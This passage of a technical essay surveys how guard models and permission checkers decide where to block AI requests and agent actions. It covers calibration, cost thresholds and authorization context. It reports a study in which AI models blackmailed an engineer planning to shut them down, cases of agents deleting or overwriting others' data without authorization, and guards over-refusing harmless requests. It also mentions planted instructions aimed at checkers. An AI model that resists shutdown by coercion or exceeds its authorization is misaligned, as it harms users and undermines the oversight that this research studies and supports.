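But the debate can also move cases away from the line. For the rule about repetition, GPT-5-mini wrote a conversation in which a user asks whether adding bets to a combined bet raises the payout, whether adding them lowers it, and whether removing some lowers it. The judges disagreed about whether these were the same question reworded. In the second round each judge switched sides, so they still disagreed. GPT-5-mini then replaced one of the questions with an unrelated one about cashing out early. The revised conversation is easier to judge, so it is less useful for locating the line. Dataset cleaning has the same effect when it discards cases without a majority verdict.

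### Training on reasons

Unlike a set of verdicts, a written policy can also include reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* tests whether reasons help, though it studies a chatbot's own conduct rather than a filter. In the test scenarios, an AI model has a goal and an opportunity to pursue it unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over three kinds of scenario.

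Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then regenerated the replies with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about its role and respect human decisions, and removed the instruction before training. The new replies more often explained why the unethical option was wrong, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. The difference was similar when the datasets were the same size, so the amount of data doesn't explain it. But the instruction also encouraged openness and deference to people, so it may have changed more than the reasons in the replies.

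Training on cases like the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on that test but didn't reduce it in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

The conversations in which Claude advises a user on a difficult choice worked better. They matched the best test result with about 1/28 of the data, and the model trained on them also did best in an automated audit. The final rewriting step mattered most. Without it, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

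In the two-feature example, the photographer's question showed the learner that intent mattered and wording didn't. A sentence stating this could have taught the same thing, which suggests why reasons might help. But Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work, and they didn't test whether reasons help a guard model learn where the boundary is.

### Where the words run out

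Written rules have borderline cases too. Oesterling and colleagues point out that a ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a teacher may quote a slur, and adding a clause about quotation means choosing between values. Until someone makes that choice, a model that labels cases may invent an answer. *L\*LM* (2024), which learns rules by questioning a language model, therefore lets the model reply "unsure". In some of its experiments, however, the researchers counted every "unsure" as a "no", which decides the unclear cases without anyone considering them.

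People often work out a rule as they label. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* analyses annotators who decline to answer a type of difficult question until they have seen enough examples to decide. It shows that learning is still possible but takes more questions, and how many more depends on how soon the annotators decide. An unclear policy can therefore slow learning without preventing it, as long as someone eventually settles the unclear points.

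In BARRED, the models decide borderline cases. One generated reply explained how an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response, works in flu vaccines. One judge at first classified this as health advice, then changed its verdict because the advocate and the other judge both classified the reply as purely informational. That reading is sensible, but the policy's writers didn't choose it. The advocate would have argued for the opposite verdict if BARRED had assigned it, so its agreement was no evidence that the verdict was right.

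Because GPT-5-mini writes, defends and judges every case, the debate can fail to correct any misunderstanding that all the copies share. The result on health advice shows that a trained model can avoid some of its teacher's mistakes. But the same model scored 99% on generated health cases and only 89% on those from an existing human-labelled dataset. This gap probably arises because GPT-5-mini rarely writes some of the kinds of case that the filter gets wrong. Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation, since people had checked the labels of the generated test cases.

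Kutasov and colleagues got results even worse than the drop from 22% to 15% when they selected training replies with a model that scores how good a reply is. They think the scoring model, like Claude itself, had a poor sense of proper behaviour in these scenarios.

People still need to check some of the generated cases, including ones on which all the models agree. Disputed cases may also show the policy's writers where they need to add a sentence. In more than 30% of 1,350 debates about research plans, the judges disagreed at some point with each other or with the intended verdict, though some of those cases were just badly written.

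## How does the problem change when actions are judged?

Adding a sentence to a policy can settle how to judge an unclear request. But when a checker judges an AI agent's action, the right judgment often depends on information outside the policy, whether that is what the user asked for, what the agent did earlier, or what is on the disk that a command is about to change.

### One command, four verdicts

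Suppose a user asks a programming agent to run some tests and tidy up afterwards, and the agent proposes to delete the temporary folder `/tmp/run7`. If the agent created the folder for its test files, deleting it is part of the job. But the same command may destroy a colleague's only copy of some results if the agent came across the folder and assumed that nobody was using it.

| Where the folder came from | What the user asked for | Verdict |
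|---|---|---|
| The agent created it for its test files | Run the tests and tidy up | safe |
| The agent found it and assumed it was unused | Run the tests and tidy up | unsafe |
| The agent found it | Delete my folder `/tmp/run7` | safe |
| The agent created it, but a colleague has since saved results there | Run the tests and tidy up | unsafe |

The second and third rows differ in authorisation, and the first and fourth differ in the command's effect. Whether anyone can undo the deletion also matters. With a recent backup, the mistake in the second row would take a few minutes to fix, although the agent would still have gone beyond its instructions.

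A checker that reads only the command must give all four rows the same verdict, so it gets two of them wrong. In general, if a share $q$ of the cases that look identical to a checker are unsafe, its error rate on them is at least $\min(q, 1-q)$, however many labels it is trained on. The label therefore has to apply to the action together with the request, the history and the state of the machine.

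### What Claude Code's checker reads

The Claude Code checker sees the user's messages, the proposed command, and the agent's earlier commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checker to approve a command. It also removes the output of earlier commands, mainly because a file or web page may contain planted instructions. The checker could therefore tell the first row, where an earlier command created the folder, from the second, where none did, but it couldn't tell the first row from the fourth.

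It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident Anthropic uses as an example, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from its 52 real dangerous actions, the checker had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorised the action. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's shared history. The checker missed 17% of the real actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

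Anthropic later compared the checker with people. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one dangerous command among the ordinary permission prompts of a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands and the checker stopped 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the test gives little information about cases near the safety boundary.

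Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately incomplete requests. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of work tickets, but the answer key permits deleting only that user's own files. The agents' permission checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the forbidden actions, respectively. They blocked forbidden and permitted actions at similar rates, so Youden's J, the difference between those rates, was close to zero.

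These may not have been the checkers' mistakes. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in the output of any earlier command. Yang and colleagues therefore added the missing rule, such as a limit to files owned by a particular person, to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rule stated |
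|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which moving a threshold can't achieve. The exact figures are uncertain, especially for Claude Code, whose miss rate comes from only 24 actions. Its checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of them in three rounds with the original requests. The added rules were also complete because they came from the answer key, but users would probably leave some out.

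Stronger models did not make up for the missing rules. They didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code's false blocks on another set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

A checker also needs the facts to which a rule applies. If users may cancel only their own jobs, checking a cancellation requires knowing who owns the job, but the command may identify it only by number. In a common set-up with several models, adding the output of earlier commands didn't reduce misses under the original requests (58% without it, 62% with it). Once the rules were stated, adding the output reduced misses from 9% to 2%. This is a reason not to remove all output, though Anthropic had found that including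 output and the agent's explanations made its checker worse. Anthropic has since added selected facts, such as whether a project has unsaved changes that a command could discard.

Codex's checker rates authorisation and risk separately before it decides. When the rules were stated, it gave 30 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating and a medium risk rating. It still approved 16 of them, letting low severity excuse a clear breach of the rules. For 15 of those 16, its reasons mentioned that the damage would be small or reversible.

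### Pairs of action sequences

The safety of an agent's action can depend on earlier file access or later network activity, so *BraveGuard* (2026) labels the agent's whole run as safe or unsafe. This keeps the context, but a single label doesn't identify the step that a checker should stop.

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) start with a run in which the agent does something unsafe at one marked step. They keep everything before that step and rewrite the rest twice. In one version the agent declines, and in the other it recognises the risk and finishes the task safely. A separate harmless run uses the same tools, so that a tool's name doesn't predict the verdict.

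They trained a small guard model on 3,000 examples produced this way. They then used reinforcement learning that gave more weight to whichever cases, safe or unsafe, the model was judging less accurately. The model's accuracy averaged 84.8% on two tests of individual steps, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.4. The extra weighting narrowed the gap between its accuracy on safe and unsafe cases from 13 to 8 percentage points. These results show that the whole training method works, but they don't show how much the pairs contributed.

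The paired runs share a context and differ in the action. A learner also needs pairs with the same action in different contexts, like the second and third rows of the folder example. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) provides these in a test called MobileVeto. It has 210 unsafe runs by agents that operate phone apps, each paired with a run that performs the same operations under a request that authorises them. The apps are simulated or specially instrumented, and they record what each action changes, so a run is labelled "unsafe" only if a harmful effect occurred, such as an unauthorised payment.

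The researchers also label "unsafe" and "block" separately. In one example, an agent looks up the right recipient for a money transfer at step 2, selects a different one at step 6 and confirms the payment at step 9. Only step 9 is unsafe, but a guard may reasonably block from step 6, because the agent's choice no longer follows from the user's request. Labelling step 6 unsafe might teach the guard that choosing a recipient is dangerous, while labelling only step 9 would teach it to wait until the last moment to block.

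For the decision to block, the training reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} +2 \text{ for blocking},\ -2 \text{ for allowing} & \text{at the step that does the harm,} \\ 0 & \text{earlier in the window,} \\ +1 \text{ for allowing},\ -1 \text{ for blocking} & \text{outside the window,} \end{cases}$$

where the window here runs from step 6 to step 9. On MobileVeto, the trained guard stopped 76.2% of violations, compared with 64.5% for the same model with only a prompt. Premature interventions fell from 58.6% to 5.2%. Most test runs used apps that were absent from training, but the same pipeline produced both sets, so the guard may do less well elsewhere.

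### One case in five formats

A guard trained on chat messages may miss the same harm when it appears in an agent's log. To prevent this, *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 cases from public safety datasets in several formats: a user's request, a chatbot's reply, a conversation, a log of one agent's actions and a log of several agents working together. An attempt to leak protected data might be a direct request in one version and a tool call in another. The researchers chose both clear and difficult cases.

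They then trained the smallest Qwen3Guard model with three losses. One is the usual loss for wrong verdicts. Another is a contrastive loss, which makes the model represent versions of the same case similarly and different cases differently. The third concerns confidence. Let $c$ be the probability that the model gives to its own verdict on one version, and $r$ the average probability that it gives to the correct verdict on the other versions. The loss is

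$$L_{\text{conf}} = \lambda_{\text{over}} \max(0,\ c - r - \delta_+)^2 + \lambda_{\text{under}} \max(0,\ r - c - \delta_-)^2,$$

where $\delta_+$ and $\delta_-$ are small tolerances. If the model is 97% sure about an agent log but gives the correct verdict only 60% on average in the other formats, this loss pushes its confidence down. The researchers set $\lambda_{\text{over}}$ higher than $\lambda_{\text{under}}$ because people can review an uncertain verdict, whereas a system may act on a confident one automatically.

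The next table gives F1 on three tests with log formats or policies that weren't in the training data. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Agent logs (ATBench) | Policies (PolicyGuardBench) | Policies (DynaBench) | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, before training | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 43.4 |
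| Trained with the verdict loss only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 32.8 |
| With the contrastive loss added | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 30.0 |
| UniGuard, with all three losses | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 | not available |

UniGuard's average F1 is 45 points higher than the original model's. About 32 of those points came from ordinary training on the new data and 13 from the contrastive loss. The confidence loss hardly changed F1 but removed most of the calibration error. On ordinary requests and replies, the model did about as well as before.

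Specialised guards still beat UniGuard on the kind of test they specialise in. AgentDoG scored 71.1 on agent logs, and PolicyGuard scored 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench but only 7.1 on agent logs. UniGuard's scores are also modest, given that a model that flags everything would get an F1 of 66.7 on a test where half the cases are unsafe.

The method assumes that the correct verdict is the same in every format. If a generator added a statement of permission while turning a request into an agent log, the correct verdict would change, but the contrastive loss would train the model to ignore the permission. Rewriting a case also doesn't move it closer to the policy's boundary, so all five versions of a blatant request are clear cases.

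### A safe set that grows by measurement

Engineers can often measure how close a physical system is to its safety limit. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) used such measurements in SafeOpt, a method that searches for a system's best setting while trying only settings it has established as safe. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied SafeOpt to the controller of a four-rotor drone.

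Let $f(x)$ be the drone's performance at setting $x$, and call the setting safe if $f(x)$ is at least $h$. SafeOpt needs at least one setting known to be safe. It tries a safe setting and gets a noisy measurement of $f$. It then fits the measurements with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a curve and how uncertain each part of it is. For each setting, the model gives a range from $\ell(x)$ to $u(x)$ that very probably contains $f(x)$.

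The method also needs a limit $L$ on how fast performance can change from one setting to another. If performance at $x$ is at least $\ell(x)$, then at another setting $x'$ it is at least $\ell(x) - L\,d(x, x')$, where $d$ is the distance between the settings. SafeOpt adds $x'$ to the safe set if

$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x, x') \ge h.$$

Suppose $h$ is 0, $L$ is 2 and the setting 1.0 is known to be safe. A measurement there puts performance between 0.8 and 1.0, so every setting up to 1.4 is safe. At 1.4 the range is 0.5 to 0.7, which extends the safe set to 1.65, and a measurement at 1.65 extends it to about 1.81. If performance really falls by 0.75 per unit, the line is at 2.2, and the steps get smaller as SafeOpt approaches it. With an uncertainty of 0.1 either way, the safe set never grows beyond about 2.07. Repeated measurements can shrink the remaining gap by reducing the uncertainty.

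SafeOpt next tries the setting with the widest range among the safe ones that might extend the safe set or be the best. Sui and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every setting it tries is safe and it eventually gets close to the best setting it can reach safely. It can't reach a better setting on the far side of an unsafe region.

SafeOpt was tested on data from 351 spinal stimulations of injured rats, where a poor choice of electrodes can be painful. It explored a large part of the choices it could reach safely. A standard method without the safety rule soon picked stimulations below the safety threshold.

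The proof requires $L$ to be a true limit. In the drone example, if engineers set it to 0.5, the method would classify everything up to 2.6 as safe after the first measurement, well past the line. If they set it to 8, the first step would be only 0.1. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises most such methods for adding a critical setting like this, and uses the statistical model directly instead. Sui and colleagues had noted that SafeOpt can work without $L$, but its safety then depends on whether the model's assumptions about smoothness are right.

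### Barriers learned from labelled points

A control barrier function $b(x)$ is positive in safe states, negative in unsafe ones and zero on the line. The controller may do anything that satisfies

$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\alpha(b),$$

where $\alpha$ increases with $b$ and $\alpha(0) = 0$. For example, let $b$ be a robot's distance from a wall in metres and let $\alpha(b)$ equal $b$ per second. The robot may approach at 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, at half a metre per second from half a metre away, and not at all once it reaches the wall.

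If the robot has no map, it has to learn the function. In *Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions Using a Supervised Machine Learning Approach*, Srinivasan, Dabholkar and colleagues (2020) learned it from points labeled safe or unsafe. The unsafe examples are points that a laser rangefinder detects on the surfaces of obstacles. For each one, the method adds a safe example at a fixed distance $d$ back along the beam. A support vector machine then separates the two sets, with an infinite penalty for misclassifying an unsafe point and a finite one for misclassifying a safe point.

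These are contrast pairs whose two points are a known distance apart. In the earlier formula for the learned line, $m_u$ is 0 and $m_s$ is $d$, so the maximum-margin rule would put the line $d/2$ in front of the obstacle. This is approximate because the real boundary is curved. The labels are still only safe or unsafe, but the researchers' placement of the points keeps the error small and on the cautious side.

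The guarantee against collisions holds if the learned unsafe region covers every obstacle, including the surfaces between the measured points, so the laser beams must be close together. A robot that learns as it moves has this guarantee only for its immediate surroundings. In simulations with five obstacles, the researchers compared the robot's paths with those of a controller that knew the obstacles exactly. In a space measuring 3.2 by 2, the gap between the paths, by a standard measure, averaged 0.06 when the robot had data on all the obstacles beforehand and 0.09 when it learned on the way.

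### When crossing the line is the only way to find it

The rangefinder locates a wall without the robot touching it, and SafeOpt's first measurement shows how far the next step can go. If the drone's only feedback were "safe" or "crashed", a safe flight at 1.0 wouldn't show whether 1.4 was safe too, and the engineers would get their first evidence of an unsafe setting by crashing. Sui and colleagues rule out the usual active-learning methods for finding a threshold because they sample on both sides of it. Sampling on both sides does no harm when people label written requests, but an agent that tries a deletion to learn how it will be judged may already have destroyed the folder.

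Software developers can get some of the benefits of measurement by rehearsing an action. In the simulated apps of Zhang and colleagues, a payment can go through without moving real money. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a checker that rehearses commands in the agent's own workspace. Caper saves a snapshot, disconnects the network, runs the command and reports the effects to a language model. It keeps the changes if the model approves and restores the snapshot otherwise.

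The test of Caper used 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the twins. Without the report of effects, the same model blocked 61.8% of the twins. It blocked just as many when it had to predict the effects from the command and the files it referred to, but fewer tasks ended in harm than with Caper (3.9% compared with 7.8%). Observing the effects therefore helped mainly by reducing false blocks.

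A tiny change to a command can completely change its effect. The command `rm -rf build/*` empties one folder, while `rm -rf build /*`, with one extra space, tries to delete nearly everything on the machine. A rehearsal therefore doesn't provide anything like SafeOpt's limit $L$, and Caper has to rehearse every new command, however closely it resembles one that was safe.

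## Where should the line go while its place is uncertain?

Better examples and clearer rules reduce the number of requests a filter has to guess about, but some will remain, and the filter still has to block or allow them. The better choice depends on how likely the request is to be harmful, and on how bad it would be to block a harmless request or allow a harmful one.

### The cost of each mistake

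Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful. Suppose that a false refusal costs $c_{\text{false}}$, a miss costs $c_{\text{miss}}$ and correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_{\text{false}}$. Allowing the request has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{false}} < p\,c_{\text{miss}}, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}} + c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

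The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false refusal. If they are equally bad, the filter should block any request with more than a 50% chance of being harmful. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold is 9.1%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1%, so the filter should block a request that has a 99.8% chance of being harmless.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives a more general version of the rule and applies it to credit card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. Approving a payment earns 2% of its value if it is legitimate and loses all of it if it isn't. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. A safety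 filter likewise needs a lower threshold for help with a biological weapon than for an insult. But while the bank knows the size of each payment, somebody has to judge how much harm a missed weapons request would do.

### Can a filter's score serve as the probability?

The rule works only if the filter is calibrated, meaning that its scores $p$ match how often requests are actually harmful. Of the requests it scores at 0.1%, for example, about one in a thousand should be harmful.

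The mix of training examples can spoil calibration. Training sets are often about half harmful, and ordinary traffic isn't. If a share $b$ of the training examples and a share $b'$ of real requests are harmful, Elkan's correction for a score $p$ is equivalent to

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

Suppose half of a classifier's training examples are harmful but only 400 in a million real requests are. A score of 0.5 then means a 0.04% chance of harm, and a score of 0.99 means 3.8%. To block requests with at least a 0.1% chance of harm, the operator should set the threshold at 0.71. This correction assumes that real requests of each kind look like the training examples of that kind and that only the proportions differ, so it can't make up for a lack of training examples near the boundary.

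Guard models also tend to be overconfident. Researchers usually measure this by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ of the $N$ predictions fall in bin $m$. ECE stands for expected calibration error. If a model is 95% confident in 100 predictions and gets 80 of them right, that bin is off by 15 percentage points.

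Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Even the best had an average calibration error of 14.4 points on requests and 11.4 on replies. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Safety Reconstructed* with thirteen models, most of which weren't in the earlier one. On XSTest's requests, the errors ranged from 3.3 points for WildGuard to 22.8 for a small Granite Guardian model. The largest version of Qwen3Guard had an error of 7.9.

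On PHTest, a set of alarming-sounding prompts such as one about killing a mosquito, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard each had a calibration error of about 24 points. That figure may overstate the problem, because Lek and colleagues used only the harmless prompts in the set. Suppose that a tenth of all requests that look like these are harmful. A perfectly calibrated filter would give each one a 10% chance of harm, and a test on the harmless ones alone would record an error of 10 points. But WildGuard flagged 23% of the prompts as harmful, so much of its error is probably real.

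The guard that Lek and colleagues built had the lowest average error, 8.8 points, compared with 13.8 for Qwen3Guard. It estimates how probable a request's words would be if the request were unsafe and if it were safe, then compares the two. Turning that comparison into a probability requires a base rate, the share of requests that are harmful. The researchers assumed half, but an operator could put in the real share.

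Even an average error as low as three points gives little information about accuracy at a threshold of 0.1%. To check that one in a thousand requests with a score of 0.1% is harmful, a developer would need about 10,000 requests with that score to find ten harmful ones, but XSTest has only 450 prompts in total.

Operators therefore often set the threshold by limiting the false-positive rate, which requires only that harmful cases score higher than harmless ones. Even this can fail near the line. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model as a guard and allowed it to block at most 1% of harmless cases. Reasoning improved the model's overall accuracy, but under this limit it caught only 13.8% of harmful cases when it reasoned first, compared with 40.0% when it answered directly. On chatbot replies to XSTest prompts, the reasoning version caught 97.4%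 of harmful replies and blocked 17.9% of harmless ones without the limit. With the limit, it caught no harmful replies, because some harmless replies scored as high as any harmful one. Reasoning seems to push scores towards the extremes. In one example, an untuned Llama model's score for a harmless input rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned.

Developers can improve calibration after training. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, temperature scaling reduced a non-reasoning guard's calibration error from 4.3 points to 1.5. But such corrections may not carry over to new kinds of request. *CorrectGuard* (2026) describes models that estimate whether a guard's verdict is right. On datasets they weren't trained on, these models still ranked verdicts well, but even the best-calibrated one had an error of about 20 points.

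### How many blocked requests are harmful?

The next table compares two filters on a hypothetical set of one million requests, 400 of which are harmful. That is roughly the share of OpenAI's 2022 traffic that involved self-harm. Both filters catch 95% of the harmful requests.

| | Blocks 0.4% of harmless requests | Blocks 0.05% of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 380 | 380 |
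| Harmful requests missed | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 3,998 | 500 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 9% | 43% |

More than nine in ten of the people whom the first filter turns away have done nothing wrong, even though it classifies 99.6% of requests correctly. (A filter that blocked nothing would be right slightly more often, 99.96% of the time.)

Whether the first filter is worth having depends on how much worse a miss is than a false refusal. Count each false refusal as one unit of loss. If a miss counts as 1,000 units, the total loss is 400,000 with no filter, about 24,000 with the first filter and about 20,500 with the second. Misses make up most of the loss with either filter, so the eightfold difference in false refusals hardly matters. If a miss counts as ten units, the total is 4,000 with no filter, about 4,200 with the first and about 700 with the second,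 so the first filter is slightly worse than none. The threshold for blocking gives the same answer, since it is 9.1% at this ratio and only 8.7% of the requests the first filter blocks are harmful.

### A tight line around known safe cases

The cost rule can also place the line in a gap with no labelled examples. In the earlier example, the highest safe case was at $a = 0.40$ on the danger scale and the lowest unsafe one at $b = 0.75$. If the policy's line is equally likely to be anywhere between them, the chance that a request at $x$ is unsafe rises steadily from 0 at $a$ to 1 at $b$. The cheapest place for the learned line is then

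$$a + (b-a)\,\frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}} + c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the line should go at the midpoint, 0.575, which is also where the maximum-margin rule puts it. If a miss is ten times as bad, the line moves to 0.43. At 1,000 times, it moves to 0.4003, almost at the last known safe case.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, proposed a similar approach for AI systems that act on people's behalf, which is to look for a category that is both simple and narrow. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains it with a guessing game in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits these answers, but it also includes −1 and enormous numbers unlike any of the examples. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and includes far less. A list of just the four known members would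 include the least, but it isn't simple and would exclude every new number.

The argument for this is that nobody can list every danger in advance. Suppose an AI system has to make a burrito and has seen five burritos and five other things. A rule that merely separates the two groups need not exclude poison. Adding a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin to the forbidden examples might not rule out ricin, and adding ricin might not rule out radioactive iodine. A narrow category based on the five good burritos excludes all three, because none of the five contained anything like them.

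Arbital also describes limits to the approach. The category has to cover the burrito itself, not its appearance, since a poisoned burrito can look identical to a safe one. A system that searches hard enough for an extreme option might also find a dangerous one, even within a narrow category. One suggested safeguard is to have the system flag any unusual step in its plan and ask the user before taking it. In the comments, readers proposed treating the idea as ordinary classification with a large penalty for wrongly approving something. Yudkowsky replied that the examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed, so the system should stay very close to what people have approved.

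False refusals hurt people too. A filter with its line at 0.4003 would block everything from there to the policy's line at 0.70, which is 30% of the scale. Chegini and colleagues describe how a company loses users when its filter blocks legitimate questions. The harm to a user can be much greater. If someone who has mixed bleach and ammonia can't stop coughing, a refusal could contribute to a serious injury, and the ratio of 1,000 to 1 no longer holds. Refusals also delay defenders during an attack, as happened to Hugging Face's team.

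A conservative boundary suits some systems better than others. An agent about to delete an unfamiliar folder can ask its user first, which takes a few seconds, but a chatbot that refuses a medical question may leave the user without help. The choice also depends on how likely an unfamiliar request is to be unsafe. A request can be far from every safe example just because nobody thought to collect one like it.

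### A threshold that catches every known harmful case

A developer could start from the harmful examples instead and choose the most permissive threshold that still catches all of them. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) did this with three classifiers in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from ToxiGen. They set each classifier's threshold at the lowest score of any harmful prompt and compared it with the threshold that gave the highest Youden's J.

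| Classifier | Threshold with best J | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked | Threshold that catches all 100 | Harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 14 | 6 | 0.13 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 15 | 25 | 0.15 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0 | 3 | 0.80 | 3 |

BERT had to block 53 more harmless prompts to catch the last 14 harmful ones, which lowered its precision from 0.93 to 0.63. The lowest-scoring prompts labelled harmful determine the threshold, so a single mislabelled or very unusual one can make a filter far stricter.

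The guarantee of no misses covers only those 100 prompts. A new harmful prompt from the same source is as likely as any of them to score lowest of the 101, so on average about 1% of new ones will get through. Catching all 100 is not enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a miss rate of nearly 3%. Kezins and colleagues also scored 10,000 harmful prompts from ToxiGen and found minimum scores of 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all well below the thresholds in the table. The threshold gives no assurance for kinds of harm that ToxiGen doesn't cover.

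They then tried to get a guarantee that covered more than the observed prompts. They drew boxes around the classifiers' internal representations of the 10,000 harmful prompts and calculated the lowest possible score in each box. If that score were above the threshold, the classifier would catch every prompt represented inside. No classifier passed. Failure was certain for the single box enclosing all 10,000 prompts, because some of those prompts already scored below the threshold.

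A looser method, which fitted a statistical distribution to the same representations, estimated that Llama would catch only 80% of such prompts, although Llama had caught all 100 in the test. The estimate is rough because the fitted distribution left out correlations between Llama's internal features.

### Between answering and refusing

The cost rule compares two options, but a system can have others, such as passing doubtful cases to a better judge. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false refusal, and a second check is always right and only a thousandth as bad as a false refusal. Then it is worth checking any request with more than a one-in-a-million chance of harm.

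Anthropic built such a system, called Constitutional Classifiers++. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot already produces, screens every conversation with almost no extra computation. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier based on a small Claude model. The system combined the two scores and flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, clearing about 99% of what the probe had passed on. The corresponding rate for Anthropic's original classifiers was 0.38% of traffic.

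The two-stage design doesn't explain most of that drop. The older design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Anthropic rebuilt it with newer training. A single classifier that read both sides of the conversation refused 0.038%, and an early two-stage version refused 0.036% with less than a fifth of the computation. So the second stage mainly reduced the computation needed to run a good classifier. Anthropic also partly chose the refusal rates, because it had set the thresholds of several of these systems to flag 0.1% of a public collection of conversations.

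Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the technical paper counts all refusals, including correct ones. Either way, the figure doesn't show how the system treats requests near the line. In a separate comparison, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers, which is one reason not to let it refuse anything by itself. Anthropic suggests that targeted examples could teach future classifiers exactly where the boundary lies.

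Passing cases on to a second judge works only if the first judge tends to be less confident about the cases it gets wrong. The guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* was wrong on 17.2% of all cases but only 5.5% of the half it was more confident about. Its error rate on the other half must have been about 29%, so a second judge would have plenty to correct. Without the training loss that penalises misplaced confidence, Pham and colleagues' guard would have passed most of its cases on, which defeats the purpose if people have to review them.

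Instead of refusing a request, a system can also pass it to a weaker model, as happens when Fable 5's filter blocks a request inside its safety margin. If the weaker model's answer is 80% as useful to the user, a false positive loses only a fifth as much value as a refusal would, and the threshold for intervening can fall to about a fifth of its previous level. The fallback makes sense only if the danger comes from the stronger model's abilities. It offers little protection against a request for an insult, which any model can write.

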